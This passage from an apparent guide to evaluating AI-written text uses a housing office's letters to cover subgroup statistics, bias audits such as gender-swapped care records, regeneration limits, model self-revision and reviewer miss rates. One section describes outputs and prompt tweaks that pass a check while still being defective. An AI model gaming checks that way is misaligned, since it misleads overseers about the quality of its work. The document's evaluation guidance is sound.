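Without correction, the office would flag all five. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 20, the next with 0.05 divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. It flags one language here and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets each limit by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank and dividing by 20. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that language and every language with a smaller p-value, which makes three here. It allows more false alarms, but keeps their expected share among the flagged groups at or below 5%.

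Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search, because a false alarm adds only an hour or so of extra reading. Holm is better if the office is about to tell a supplier or a regulator that its letters fail speakers of a particular language. With either method, the correction must include every comparison the office made. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python model-comparison library that applies both methods to the full set, so that users can't correct only the comparisons they want to report.

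Missing a weak group is the opposite risk. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. To have 80% power at the 5% level, the office needs roughly this many letters from each of two groups with defect rates p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The office needs about 23 letters per group to distinguish a 30% rate of poor output from a 2% rate. To distinguish 5% from 2%, it needs about 585 letters per group, which take 29 hours to read. If it divides its significance threshold of 0.05 by 20 to allow for testing 20 languages, that second comparison needs about 1,110 letters per group.

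A group of 300 letters can't supply a sample of 585 letters. If the office suspects a modest problem in a group that small, it should read every letter, which takes 15 hours. Barring reviewer mistakes, it will then know the group's exact defect rate in this batch. The rate in future batches will be less certain, because 15 defects in 300 letters would be compatible with a long-run rate between about 3% and 8%.

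An office that reads too few letters may find no evidence of a problem and wrongly conclude that there isn't one. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit of a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged safe items 8 percentage points more often when it couldn't identify their language than when they were in English. But there were only 12 safe items in the unidentified group and 46 in English, so a single item could move the smaller group's rate by more than 8 points. The test had a power of about 11%, and would have reached 80% only if the system had wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe items in the unidentified group. The audit rightly did not count the gap as real, but it also could not show that the system treated the two groups alike.

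Statisticians who need estimates for many small groups often use data from the other groups to improve each estimate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, which moves each group's observed rate towards a prediction based on features of the groups, and moves it further when the observed rate is less precise. This usually gives better estimates overall, but it can hide the group the office is looking for. Suppose six of 20 letters in one language are defective, the predicted rate is 3%, and true rates typically differ from the prediction by about three percentage points. The observed rate of 30% then gets a weight of only 8%, and the adjusted estimate is about 5%. The office should therefore keep the raw counts beside the adjusted rates and read more letters wherever the observed and adjusted rates are far apart.

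### Starting from the failures

Collecting failures and looking for what they have in common can reveal groups that a breakdown misses because nobody thought to list them. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a way to do this, borrowed from qualitative research, in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*. A person who knows the subject reads outputs, starting with at least 30, and writes free-form notes on what is wrong with each. The person concentrates on the first fault in each output, because an early error can cause later ones, then groups similar notes into failure types and counts the outputs in each. An AI agent can then search the remaining outputs for likely examples, which the person accepts or rejects. The work stops when further reading no longer reveals new types or changes the old ones, which takes about 100 varied outputs as a rough guide.

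In a random sample of 30 housing letters, the reviewer would find fewer than one defective letter on average. The office would have to start with letters that are more likely to be defective, such as those a model judge has flagged or tenants have complained about. That makes the work feasible, but it favours the kinds of defect that the judge and tenants notice.

In *Automating Error Analysis* (2026), Husain calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. This conflicts with the advice to have experts write criteria before they see output, but the office can have experts write criteria first and then use open notes to record faults they didn't foresee.

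Once the office has collected the defective letters, it has to compare them with the good ones. If most of the defective letters concern rent arrears, this may only be because most letters do. The language with poor output stands out because it accounts for 32% of the defective letters but only 3% of the batch. In a random sample of 60 defective letters, about 19 would be in that language, compared with about two if defects were equally common in every language.

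Language models can do much of the sorting. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of how models handle text shown as images, GPT-5.2 labelled 1,000 errors and produced 415 initial codes. People reviewed every change the model proposed, and an expert then grouped the codes into a small set of categories. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) describes a tool that works out what a correct answer requires and has a model check whether each requirement is present in the faulty answer, which is a good way to classify omissions.

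Other tools group failures by clustering. *ProbeLLM* (2026) combines a description of each task with a description of the error and turns the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm then finds dense groups of failures and leaves out isolated ones. For failures at the edge of a group, the tool finds the most similar case that the model got right. It gives these pairs, along with the group's typical failures, to a language model, which describes what the failures share. In the housing office, a pair might be two similar arrears letters, one from an old-format record and one from a new-format record.

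The resulting descriptions may be wrong. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four methods could find failure patterns that the researchers already knew, and had a model score each match from 1 to 5. The best method gave GPT-4o all the failures and asked what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.5, depending on the model and the subject. An established clustering method never scored above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. The models were old, so newer ones may do better.

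People can also misread a group whose cases really do have something in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that users who saw the same group of images formed different ideas of what an image classifier was getting wrong. A description could fit most of the group even though the model did not do badly on all images of that kind. The office should therefore write down its suspicion as a testable statement, such as "letters from old-format records give the wrong deadline". It should then draw a new sample of letters from old-format records, flagged or not, and count how many give the wrong deadline.

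People may apply descriptions of a model's weaknesses too widely. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people where a model was weak and asked them, before and after, whether they would use it for each of 20 exam questions. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures. But they got worse on four of the exam subjects, apparently because they matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the second round reused the same questions and there was no untaught group for comparison.

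### Care records with only the gender changed

Sometimes each output in a group looks acceptable and the fault is visible only when outputs are compared. Rickman (2025) studied this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real records from a London local authority. Social workers in England assess what help an older person needs, and a summary that plays down someone's needs could affect how much care they get. But men and women may have different needs, so a difference between their summaries would not by itself show that the model treated them differently.

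Rickman made two versions of each record that differed only in gender. From data on 3,046 older people, Rickman selected social workers' descriptions of 200 to 500 words, excluding any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. The language model Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation, then turned "Mrs Smith" into "Mr Smith" and changed the other gendered words. Software checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs.

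Four models, BART and T5 from 2019 and Gemma and Llama 3 from 2024, summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Rickman compared the summaries' tone and how often they mentioned topics such as physical health or used particular words. She applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the topic and word tests because there were so many.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of these measures. Gemma showed the largest:

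| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to open women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes", where the man's version described the person. In one pair, the man had "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the woman's summary mentioned only her current situation and healthcare needs. A reviewer who read only the woman's summary would find nothing false in it, and even one who checked it against the record might accept the omission, because every summary leaves something out. Comparing the two summaries shows that the same model included the fracture for the man.

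Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented conditions for the men. A search for 54 medical terms across the output of all four models found only 18 cases of a summary mentioning a condition that was not in the record. The differences therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out for women.

The main finding looks solid, because several measures support it and about 400 synthetic records gave similar results. It is harder to judge how certain some individual figures are. The tests on health topics counted each word as separate evidence, although 12 of the summaries behind each model's counts came from the same record. *evalci* recommends resampling whole groups of related outputs in such cases, because treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Rickman did allow for differences between records when testing individual words. The two measures of tone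 barely correlated (0.09), so the word counts are better evidence. The study did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care, and the two newer models were small and are now old.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to how much a rare defect matters. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that chance could explain. But in one pair, it added only to the woman's summary that she made unwise decisions about her care. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence a care professional.

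*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used the same design for feedback on schoolwork. Four models commented on 600 eighth-grade essays, then commented on the same essays again with one sentence added to the request, for example that the student was Black or had an English language learner designation. When the student was described as a language learner, the feedback concentrated on spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and used words such as "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" less. The 20 words most typical of the language-learner feedback rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted.

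That increase somewhat overstates the effect, because Tan and colleagues counted the 20 words in the same feedback they had used to pick them as distinctive. The examples still show a real change of emphasis. It may not be a defect, since some language learners may want more help with grammar. A paired test can show that output depends on a feature, but the office still needs a criterion to decide whether that dependence is acceptable.

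The housing office could generate 50 letters in English and 50 in the weak language from the same 50 records. Pairs in which both letters are good or both are defective don't show which language is worse. Suppose 15 pairs have a defect only in the weak language and one has a defect only in English. If the languages were equally good, the defect in each of these 16 pairs would be equally likely to be in either language, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 1,900 tries. Differences between the tenants' records cannot explain the result, because both letters in a pair come from the same record.

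### Displays of many outputs

A table of defect rates by language and criterion may be all the housing office needs, but even this can be hard to get from existing software. El Asery, Sharma and colleagues found in *Designing Scalable and Transparent Interfaces for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of LLM Outputs* that many evaluation tools lack good ways to filter and group large sets of results, so users have to look for local faults by hand. The six people they observed valued filters and summaries but found bare percentage scores vague.

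*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares parts of outputs, because two outputs can both score 3 out of 5 for different reasons. The user supplies the outputs and writes the criteria. For each criterion, a model picks out the relevant fragments of every output, gives each a short label describing what the fragment does, and rates it as meeting or failing the criterion. The software then groups similar labels from all the outputs and displays them on a map, with passes as dots and failures as crosses.

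Grouping by label brings together passages that share few words. In explanations of the immune system for a young child, one output had cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" and another had them moving like armoured tanks. Evalet can group both under war imagery, which may be inappropriate for the child's age. In housing letters, it might group all the openings that thank the tenant or cite regulations before giving the decision.

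Ten people with experience of language-model projects tried both Evalet and a version that gave only an overall score and explanation for each output. They had 15 minutes with each version to look for problems in 100 short horror stories or advertisements and in the model's grading of them. With Evalet's fragments, they listed an average of 3.4 problems with the grading, compared with 2.3 without them (p = 0.04). They found it easier to check a short passage than a whole output, and easier to see when the model had graded similar passages differently.

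Participants did not find more problems in the outputs themselves when they used fragments. They found an average of 2.7 with fragments and 3.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. With fragments, they were more confident that they could act on what they found (5.1 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but some lost sight of overall structure and coherence. The study therefore supports Evalet more as a way to check a model judge than as a way to find faulty outputs. It was also small, and Kim and colleagues counted the problems participants wrote down without comparing them with a list of known faults.

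Evalet can show only what its model extracts. In a separate test on passages that people had marked for errors, it found about 90% of the marked sentences, but people had not marked about 40% of the sentences it picked out. Kim and colleagues warn that users can't notice missing fragments without reading the outputs. Omissions could be a bigger problem for the housing office, because a missing appeal paragraph leaves no fragment to put on the map.

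Another kind of display merges repeated wording. GROVE, from *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), draws many answers to one prompt as paths through a shared network of words, so that common phrases form thick lines and unusual answers branch off. Three online studies compared this network with a plain list. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the network when judging which of two sets of answers was more varied. With the list, they did better by about 6 points when answering specific questions about one set, and by 10 points when looking for specific differences between two sets. The office could use an overview to notice that openings in one language are oddly alike, but reviewers should then read the letters themselves.

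### Groups that remain hard to find

The office can't compare groups by a feature it hasn't recorded. It may not hold data on tenants' ethnicity or disability, or may have no lawful basis for using it this way. Paired inputs avoid part of this problem, because the office can write test records and vary the feature in them without knowing it for any real tenant. But the model may respond differently to indirect cues. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name associated with a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent than when they stated the race or gender directly.

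Groups also overlap. Ten languages, five letter types and three record formats make 150 combinations, with an average of 67 letters each and far fewer in the rare ones. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, had 78 groups with a median of 308 patients. The smallest group, uninsured Black patients, had only 30. In simulations, even 8,000 patients per group gave only 73% power to detect a five-point difference in the share of true cases the model caught. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) adds that common approximate tests become unreliable in very small groups. It is more practical to test single features first, and then only the combinations there is reason to suspect.

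Overlap between groups can also point to the wrong cause. Suppose nearly all the old-format records belong to tenants who get letters in the weak language. Breakdowns by language and by format would then both show a defect rate of about 30%, and the office couldn't determine which was responsible by reading more letters. It could instead convert 20 of the records to the new format and regenerate their letters. If the deadlines are then right, the format was probably the cause.

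A group can look worse because the criterion does not suit it. The code that checks deadlines would fail good letters in a language whose date format nobody had programmed. A limit of 25 words per sentence is looser in a language that joins several words into one. Rickman found this problem in a third measure of tone, which scored the male and female versions of the original records differently, and excluded it before comparing the summaries. The office can check for this problem by running its criteria on letters that experienced staff have written in each language. If good letters in one language often fail, the office should correct the criterion before drawing conclusions about the model.

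## When should output be regenerated, and does that repair it?

Once the housing office knows what is wrong with a letter, it can respond in five ways. The right choice depends mainly on what caused the defect.

| Response | Cause it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the letter by hand | An isolated slip | One letter gives the wrong flat number |
| Draw again with the same prompt | A random fault that most drafts avoid and a checker reliably catches | A sentence breaks off halfway |
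| Regenerate with the criticism added | A fault the model can correct once someone points it out | The decision comes in the third paragraph |
| Change the prompt, sources or model for the cohort | A cause that many letters share | The software misreads dates in old-format records |
| Stop using the model for these letters | Defects that persist after changes, or that nobody can check for | Nobody in the office reads the language |

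Editing is quick, but it repairs only the letters that someone has read, and next month's batch will have the same fault.

People who work on one output at a time mostly edit it themselves. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported 172 interventions and made clear what they had done in 149 of them. In those 149, they modified the output in 51.0% of cases, refined the prompt in 28.2%, asked the model for clarification in 13.4% and rejected the output in 7.4%. In 74.4% of all 172 interventions, they complained that the output did not suit the task, for example because it was too generic. They reported errors in only 16.9%.

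The journals probably omit some changes, because students were asked about interventions only when they had rated an output as flawed, and they rated 82.2% of outputs as perfect. Editing also makes more sense for a student with one design document than for an office with 300 letters.

### Redrawing until a letter passes

It is tempting to send every rejected letter back to the model until the checker accepts a draft. Suppose the checker misses 40% of defective drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. In the weak language, where 30% of drafts are defective, 1,000 drafts would divide like this:

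| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 120 | 665 | 785 |
| Rejected | 180 | 35 | 215 |

Of the 785 accepted drafts, 120 are defective, or 15.3%. With d for the defect rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false rejection rate, the general formula is:

defective share of accepted drafts = d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × (1 − f))

If the drafts are independent, regenerating the 215 rejected ones still leaves 15.3% of accepted drafts defective in every round, because the new drafts come from the same model and go through the same checker. In the cohort of 300, about 36 defective letters pass in the first round, and about 46 have passed by the time all 300 letters are accepted.

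Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a good accepted draft after at most N attempts:

chance = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the share of drafts that are both good and accepted (66.5%), and s is the share accepted (78.5%). The chance of sending a good letter is 66.5% with one attempt, 80.8% with two and 83.9% with three, and it cannot exceed a / s, or 84.7%. More attempts raise the chance that a letter is sent but don't make an accepted letter more likely to be good.

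Reducing the defect rate at its source works far better. If the office lowers the weak language's defect rate to 2%, the same as for the other letters, and keeps the same checker, the defective share of accepted letters falls to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.931), or about 0.9%. To get the same result through better checking alone, the office would have to cut the checker's miss rate from 40% to under 2%.

This comparison assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same, but they may change if the office switches models. Iyengar reports that a fixed set of tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain can be harder to catch. If the housing checker missed 80% of the remaining defects, about 1.7% of accepted letters would be defective, which is still much better than 15%.

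Drafts of the same letter are also unlikely to be independent, which makes regenerating it even less useful. Iyengar describes a small model that solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

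Suppose a quarter of the letters are defective every time because of something in their case records, while the rest are defective one time in 15. The overall defect rate is still 30%, and the rate among letters accepted in the first round is still 15%. But if the office regenerates rejected letters until everything passes, every letter in that quarter eventually passes with its defect, and about 27% of all the final letters are defective.

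In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming. For each task, they generated up to 200 programs, stopping when one passed basic tests, then used fuller tests to check whether it worked. Easy tasks passed within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When they counted accepting a wrong program as four times as bad as accepting a right one was good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. With a larger penalty, it could be zero. The models are old, and the effect was much weaker for some than for others, but the reasoning applies to any imperfect checker.

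The office should therefore set a low limit on redraws. In the example above, 94% of the letters the checker has rejected twice belong to the quarter that always comes out defective. A person should look at these letters and their case records before anyone runs the model again.

Regenerating the text doesn't help when the record itself is wrong, because every draft that copies the record accurately repeats the error. Someone has to correct the record first.

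### Does criticism help a model repair its text?

Adding a criticism to the prompt gives the model new information, so it can succeed where simply regenerating fails. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten questions. When the models had to improve their answers without guidance, the scores of commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 percentage points over five turns. When told which checklist items their answers had failed, most large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

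The guided scores overstate how well the models revise, because the feedback came from the same checklist the researchers used for grading. The scores do show that large models can usually make a specific correction, which is what a housing reviewer needs, but they don't measure whether the models improved anything the checklist left out.

Models can sometimes find a fault without help. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, such as a missing safety-critical detail or a reversal of cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of them when asked only to improve the answer, and 95.6% when also given feedback. For complaints taken from real conversations, it fixed 70% of the problems without the feedback and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 26% without the feedback and 53% with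 it. The figures for real complaints are rough, because a model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

The results probably differ from those in *RefineBench* because the faults are of different kinds. An error planted in a good answer conflicts with the text around it, whereas the absence of a point the task required is harder to notice from the answer alone. By the same reasoning, the prompt "please check this letter again" might fix a sentence that contradicts another, but is less likely to add a missing request for a payslip.

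Giving a model feedback can also work much better than generating a new answer from scratch. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five successive attempts, each made after feedback on the last. On 28 specialist reasoning tasks, the best model solved about 14% with independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback. Models differed in how well they used feedback. On one set of programming tasks, giving models details of the failed tests widened the gap between the best and worst from 10.8 to 51.7 percentage points. On a set of instruction-following tasks, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. An office that plans to send letters back with comments should test models that way before choosing one.

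Some revisions in that study did not address the criticism, and some models resubmitted the same text. Software can catch unchanged text by comparing the old and new versions. Yen and colleagues also found that models tended to fix far more failed requirements when the feedback writer could see the grading rubric. Giving the model a summary of earlier attempts instead of the full text could lower its success rate.

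A useful comment on a letter names the criterion, quotes the faulty passage and gives the correct information from the record. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared telling a model only that its answer was wrong with explaining where its solution had failed. After ten rounds on a set of competition mathematics problems, the explanations raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26.7 percentage points more. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and on the hardest problems even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below what they could have reached by using all the feedback. The models are old, and the feedback withheld the final answer. A housing reviewer can supply the right date, so two rounds should usually be enough to find out whether criticism will fix the letter.

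Asking a model to revise its text works poorly for some requirements, however exact the comment. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) reports that over eight rounds of revision, many models still had trouble with requirements for an exact length or particular words. If a letter needs the standard appeal paragraph word for word, having software insert it is safer than having a reviewer keep asking the model for it.

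### Repairs that break something else

A model that rewrites a whole text to fix one fault can damage the rest. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five AI research agents write long reports with citations and then revise them. When the feedback asked for one missing or incomplete point, the agents fully covered it in 90% to 94% of cases. But they also lost or weakened 24% to 39% of the points the reports had already covered. Even requests about format, such as adding a summary, damaged 14% to 28% of those points.

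A model did the grading, so some of these losses may reflect inconsistent marking. But total coverage also usually fell, by as much as 11.5 percentage points, even though the agents had just added something. Citations generally became less reliable. More detailed instructions and a separate revising agent did not solve the problem. The agents are from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful, but a reviewer should still grade a revised letter on every criterion. If only the first paragraph needs work, the office can have the model rewrite that paragraph alone and use software to put it back into the approved letter.

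Changing the prompt or the model for a whole cohort carries a similar risk on a larger scale. A prompt never states everything its author wants, and the model fills many of the gaps by default. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

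This default behaviour was not stable across model versions. When Yang and colleagues moved their prompts to newer versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3, performance on a requirement fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, the output was 48% less likely to be easy to skim. In the same way, housing letters might always have included a telephone number although the prompt never asked for one. If a new model leaves it out, the office will notice only if the number is among its criteria.

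A model may miss some requirements if the prompt lists all of them. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o followed only 85.0% of the requirements when a prompt contained 19. These models are old, and current ones can probably handle longer lists. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements outside the prompt, stating only those the model needs to be told, and testing all of them after every change of prompt or model. For the letters, the list of criteria should therefore be longer than the list of instructions.

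### Drafts that pass the check but are not good

Any check used to select drafts also favours those that pass for the wrong reasons. In programming experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, programs that passed the basic tests but failed the fuller ones were also worse in ways neither set tested. For example, they were less likely to follow the naming style the prompt asked for.

The same can happen when someone adjusts a prompt until a check passes. Suppose the office's code checks that the correct deadline appears somewhere in the letter. After several changes to the prompt, the model puts the right date in the heading, but the text still tells the tenant to reply "within 14 days of receiving this letter". The letter passes the check but gives the tenant two deadlines. Reviewers should judge a repair partly by criteria that nobody used while making it.

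Trying many versions and keeping the one that looks best creates another illusion. Suppose the office tests ten prompts on 20 letters each, and every prompt has a true defect rate of 10%. A single sample of 20 has a 12% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of the ten samples is clean is:

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰ = 73%

The office would probably choose a prompt with no observed defects and later find that one letter in ten is defective. It can use the first sample to choose a prompt, but it needs a new sample to measure that prompt's defect rate.

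Asking a model which version is better is not a safe way to confirm a repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared pairs of revisions in which the one made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. For real users' complaints, a strong model judge preferred the corrected version in only 34% of cases when a large model had written both revisions, and in 54% when a small one had. For planted errors, where it is clearer which version is right, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%. A smoother revision can still contain the original defect, so the person checking it should ask the judge whether that particular defect is gone.

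Because model judges tend to make the same mistakes, more votes may not help. Iyengar analysed one set of mathematics problems and found that, for 61% of them, taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one lowered the highest attainable share of accepted answers that were right. In a set of science questions, it raised that share for 86%. The office would have to test extra votes on its own letters before paying for them.

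### Repairing a whole cohort

When many outputs share a fault, it makes sense to repair whatever produces them. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in a test where coding agents fix bugs while talking to a simulated user. People read the simulated user's messages before the agents received them, checking for any that were implausible or gave away too much, such as the cause of the bug. When a message failed, they changed the rule, prompt or pool of information behind it instead of editing it, then regenerated the messages and checked them again.

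The review took 50 hours for 72 tasks, or about 42 minutes a task. Wu and colleagues argue that the effort does not grow with the number of tasks, because one change improves every message generated afterwards. This seems too optimistic, since every task had to pass review at least once and more tasks would mean more reading. The method saves people from correcting the same fault repeatedly, but this is one team's account of its practice, not a test of whether the method works better than editing.

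For the housing letters, suppose the office has compared languages and found the weak cohort of 300. A repair could then go as follows:

1. **Hold the batch.** The office stops all the letters until it knows how far the fault extends, then releases the languages whose samples look sound. It keeps back all 300 letters in the weak language, including those that nobody has read.
2. **Diagnose.** Suppose all but six of the 90 defective letters fail to ask for a document. The prompt includes a sample letter in that language, and the sample asks for no documents. To test whether this is the cause, the office regenerates letters from 20 of the affected records twice, once with the old sample and once with a corrected one. If the requests appear only with the corrected sample, the diagnosis is probably right. If they appear with both, a lucky redraw could explain the improvement.
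3. **Change the cause.** The office corrects the sample letter and changes nothing else, so that it can tell what made the difference. If the other six defects remain as common as before, the defect rate should fall from 30% to about 2%.
4. **Regenerate the cohort.** The model rewrites all the letters except any that a person has already read and approved. If the hold has lasted several days, the office also needs to move the reply deadlines, or tenants will lose time because of its mistake.
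5. **Grade a fresh sample.** Reviewers read letters from records that played no part in the diagnosis and grade them on every criterion. Sixty letters take three hours. If one is defective, the 95% interval for the defect rate runs up to about 9%, far below the original 30%. With only 300 letters, the office might prefer to spend 15 hours reading them all and correct the last few defects by hand.
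6. **Recheck the other cohorts.** The letters in other languages came from the old prompt, but the next batch will use the new one. The office can keep 20 test records for each of its ten languages and read the letters that the new prompt produces from them. This takes ten hours and would probably reveal a language that had broken badly. It could easily miss a rise from 2% to 5%.
7. **Record the versions.** For each letter, the office stores the versions of the model, prompt, sources and settings that produced it, as well as the criteria that reviewers used. If a similar fault appears in March, it can then see what changed in February.
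8. **Correct the letters already sent.** If the faulty sample letter has been in the prompt since September, earlier batches have the same defect. The version records show which letters to check. Tenants who never heard that they had to send a document need a new letter that explains the mistake and sets a new deadline. A person should also find out whether the office has refused or delayed anything because the document did not arrive, since no corrected letter will undo that decision.

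## How often do reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers often miss defects in the letters they read, although most of the calculations so far assume that they notice them. In two experiments, researchers planted errors in AI-generated work, and people let through about two-thirds of the errors in one and three-fifths in the other.

### Telling good from bad, and readiness to reject

Two reviewers can have the same miss rate for different reasons. One may be unable to see what is wrong with a letter, while the other sees signs of trouble but rejects a letter only when certain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, provides separate measures of a reviewer's ability to tell defective letters from good ones and their willingness to reject. It assumes that each letter arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Defective letters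 arouse more suspicion on average, but some good letters look odd and some defective ones look fine. The reviewer rejects every letter that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the threshold.

The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for defective letters and the average for good ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, the formula is:

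d′ = z(share of defective letters caught) − z(share of good letters rejected)

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. A reviewer who misses 40% of defective letters, and so catches 60%, and who rejects 5% of good letters has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A reviewer who can't tell good letters from bad rejects the same share of each, so their d′ is zero.

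With d′ fixed at 1.9, the reviewer can catch more of the 284 defective housing letters only by rejecting more of the 9,716 good ones:

| Good letters rejected | Defective letters missed | Defects caught | Good letters sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 95 | 97 |
| 5% | 40% | 170 | 486 |
| 15% | 19% | 229 | 1,457 |

A more sensitive reviewer can miss fewer defective letters without rejecting more good ones. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who rejects 5% of good letters misses 20% of defective ones.

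The office therefore can't work out what to change from the miss rate alone. A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better evidence, such as the case record, while one with a high threshold may only need to hear that sending a letter back is acceptable.

### Why rare defects, fluent prose and time pressure raise the miss rate

The best threshold depends on how common defects are. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should reject a letter only if its level of suspicion is at least R times as likely in a defective letter as in a good one, where:

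R = (good letters / defective letters) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.9 and treats a missed defect and a false rejection as equally bad. If half the letters are defective, R is 1, and a reviewer using the best threshold misses 17% of the defective letters. In the housing batch R is 34, and the same reviewer using the best threshold misses 82% of them. That reviewer would make 257 mistakes in 10,000 letters, and 233 of those would be defective letters sent to tenants. A reviewer who misses 40% of the defective letters and rejects 5% of the sound ones would make 600 mistakes, but that is roughly the right choice for someone who thinks a missed defect is nine times as bad as a false rejection.

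Reviewers may check less carefully after seeing a lot of good output. A housing reviewer who spends three minutes on each letter comes across a defective one about every hour and three-quarters, and each good letter is more reason to expect the next to be good. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). One user checked the system's work at first but stopped after a run of successes: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

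Reviewers find errors harder to spot in fluent prose because it lacks the careless spelling and layout that often reveal a person's mistakes. They also miss almost all omissions when they don't have the case record.

Time pressure probably affects sensitivity and the threshold. A hurried reviewer compares fewer facts with the record and has more reason to pass a doubtful letter, because rejecting it creates more work. Interviewees told Dissanayake and colleagues that under pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some realized only afterwards that they had been careless.

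### Errors in generated messages, notes and code

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested how well doctors check model-written drafts. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages, and could edit them before "sending". Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors failed to correct 66.6% of the flawed drafts. At least 13 doctors missed the problems in each flawed draft, and only one doctor addressed the problems in all four.

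Ninety per cent of the doctors nevertheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. More than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, so these ratings are a poor guide to how well the doctors had checked them. The miss rate is only a rough estimate because it is based on 20 doctors and four errors. We also can't tell from it whether the doctors failed to see the errors or noticed something odd and let it pass.

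A much smaller piece of evidence points the other way. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 model-written drafts of discharge notes, which found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Such an invention may be easier to catch than a missing instruction, because it contradicts what happened to the patient. But the miss rate can't be estimated with any precision from one error and six doctors, and could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

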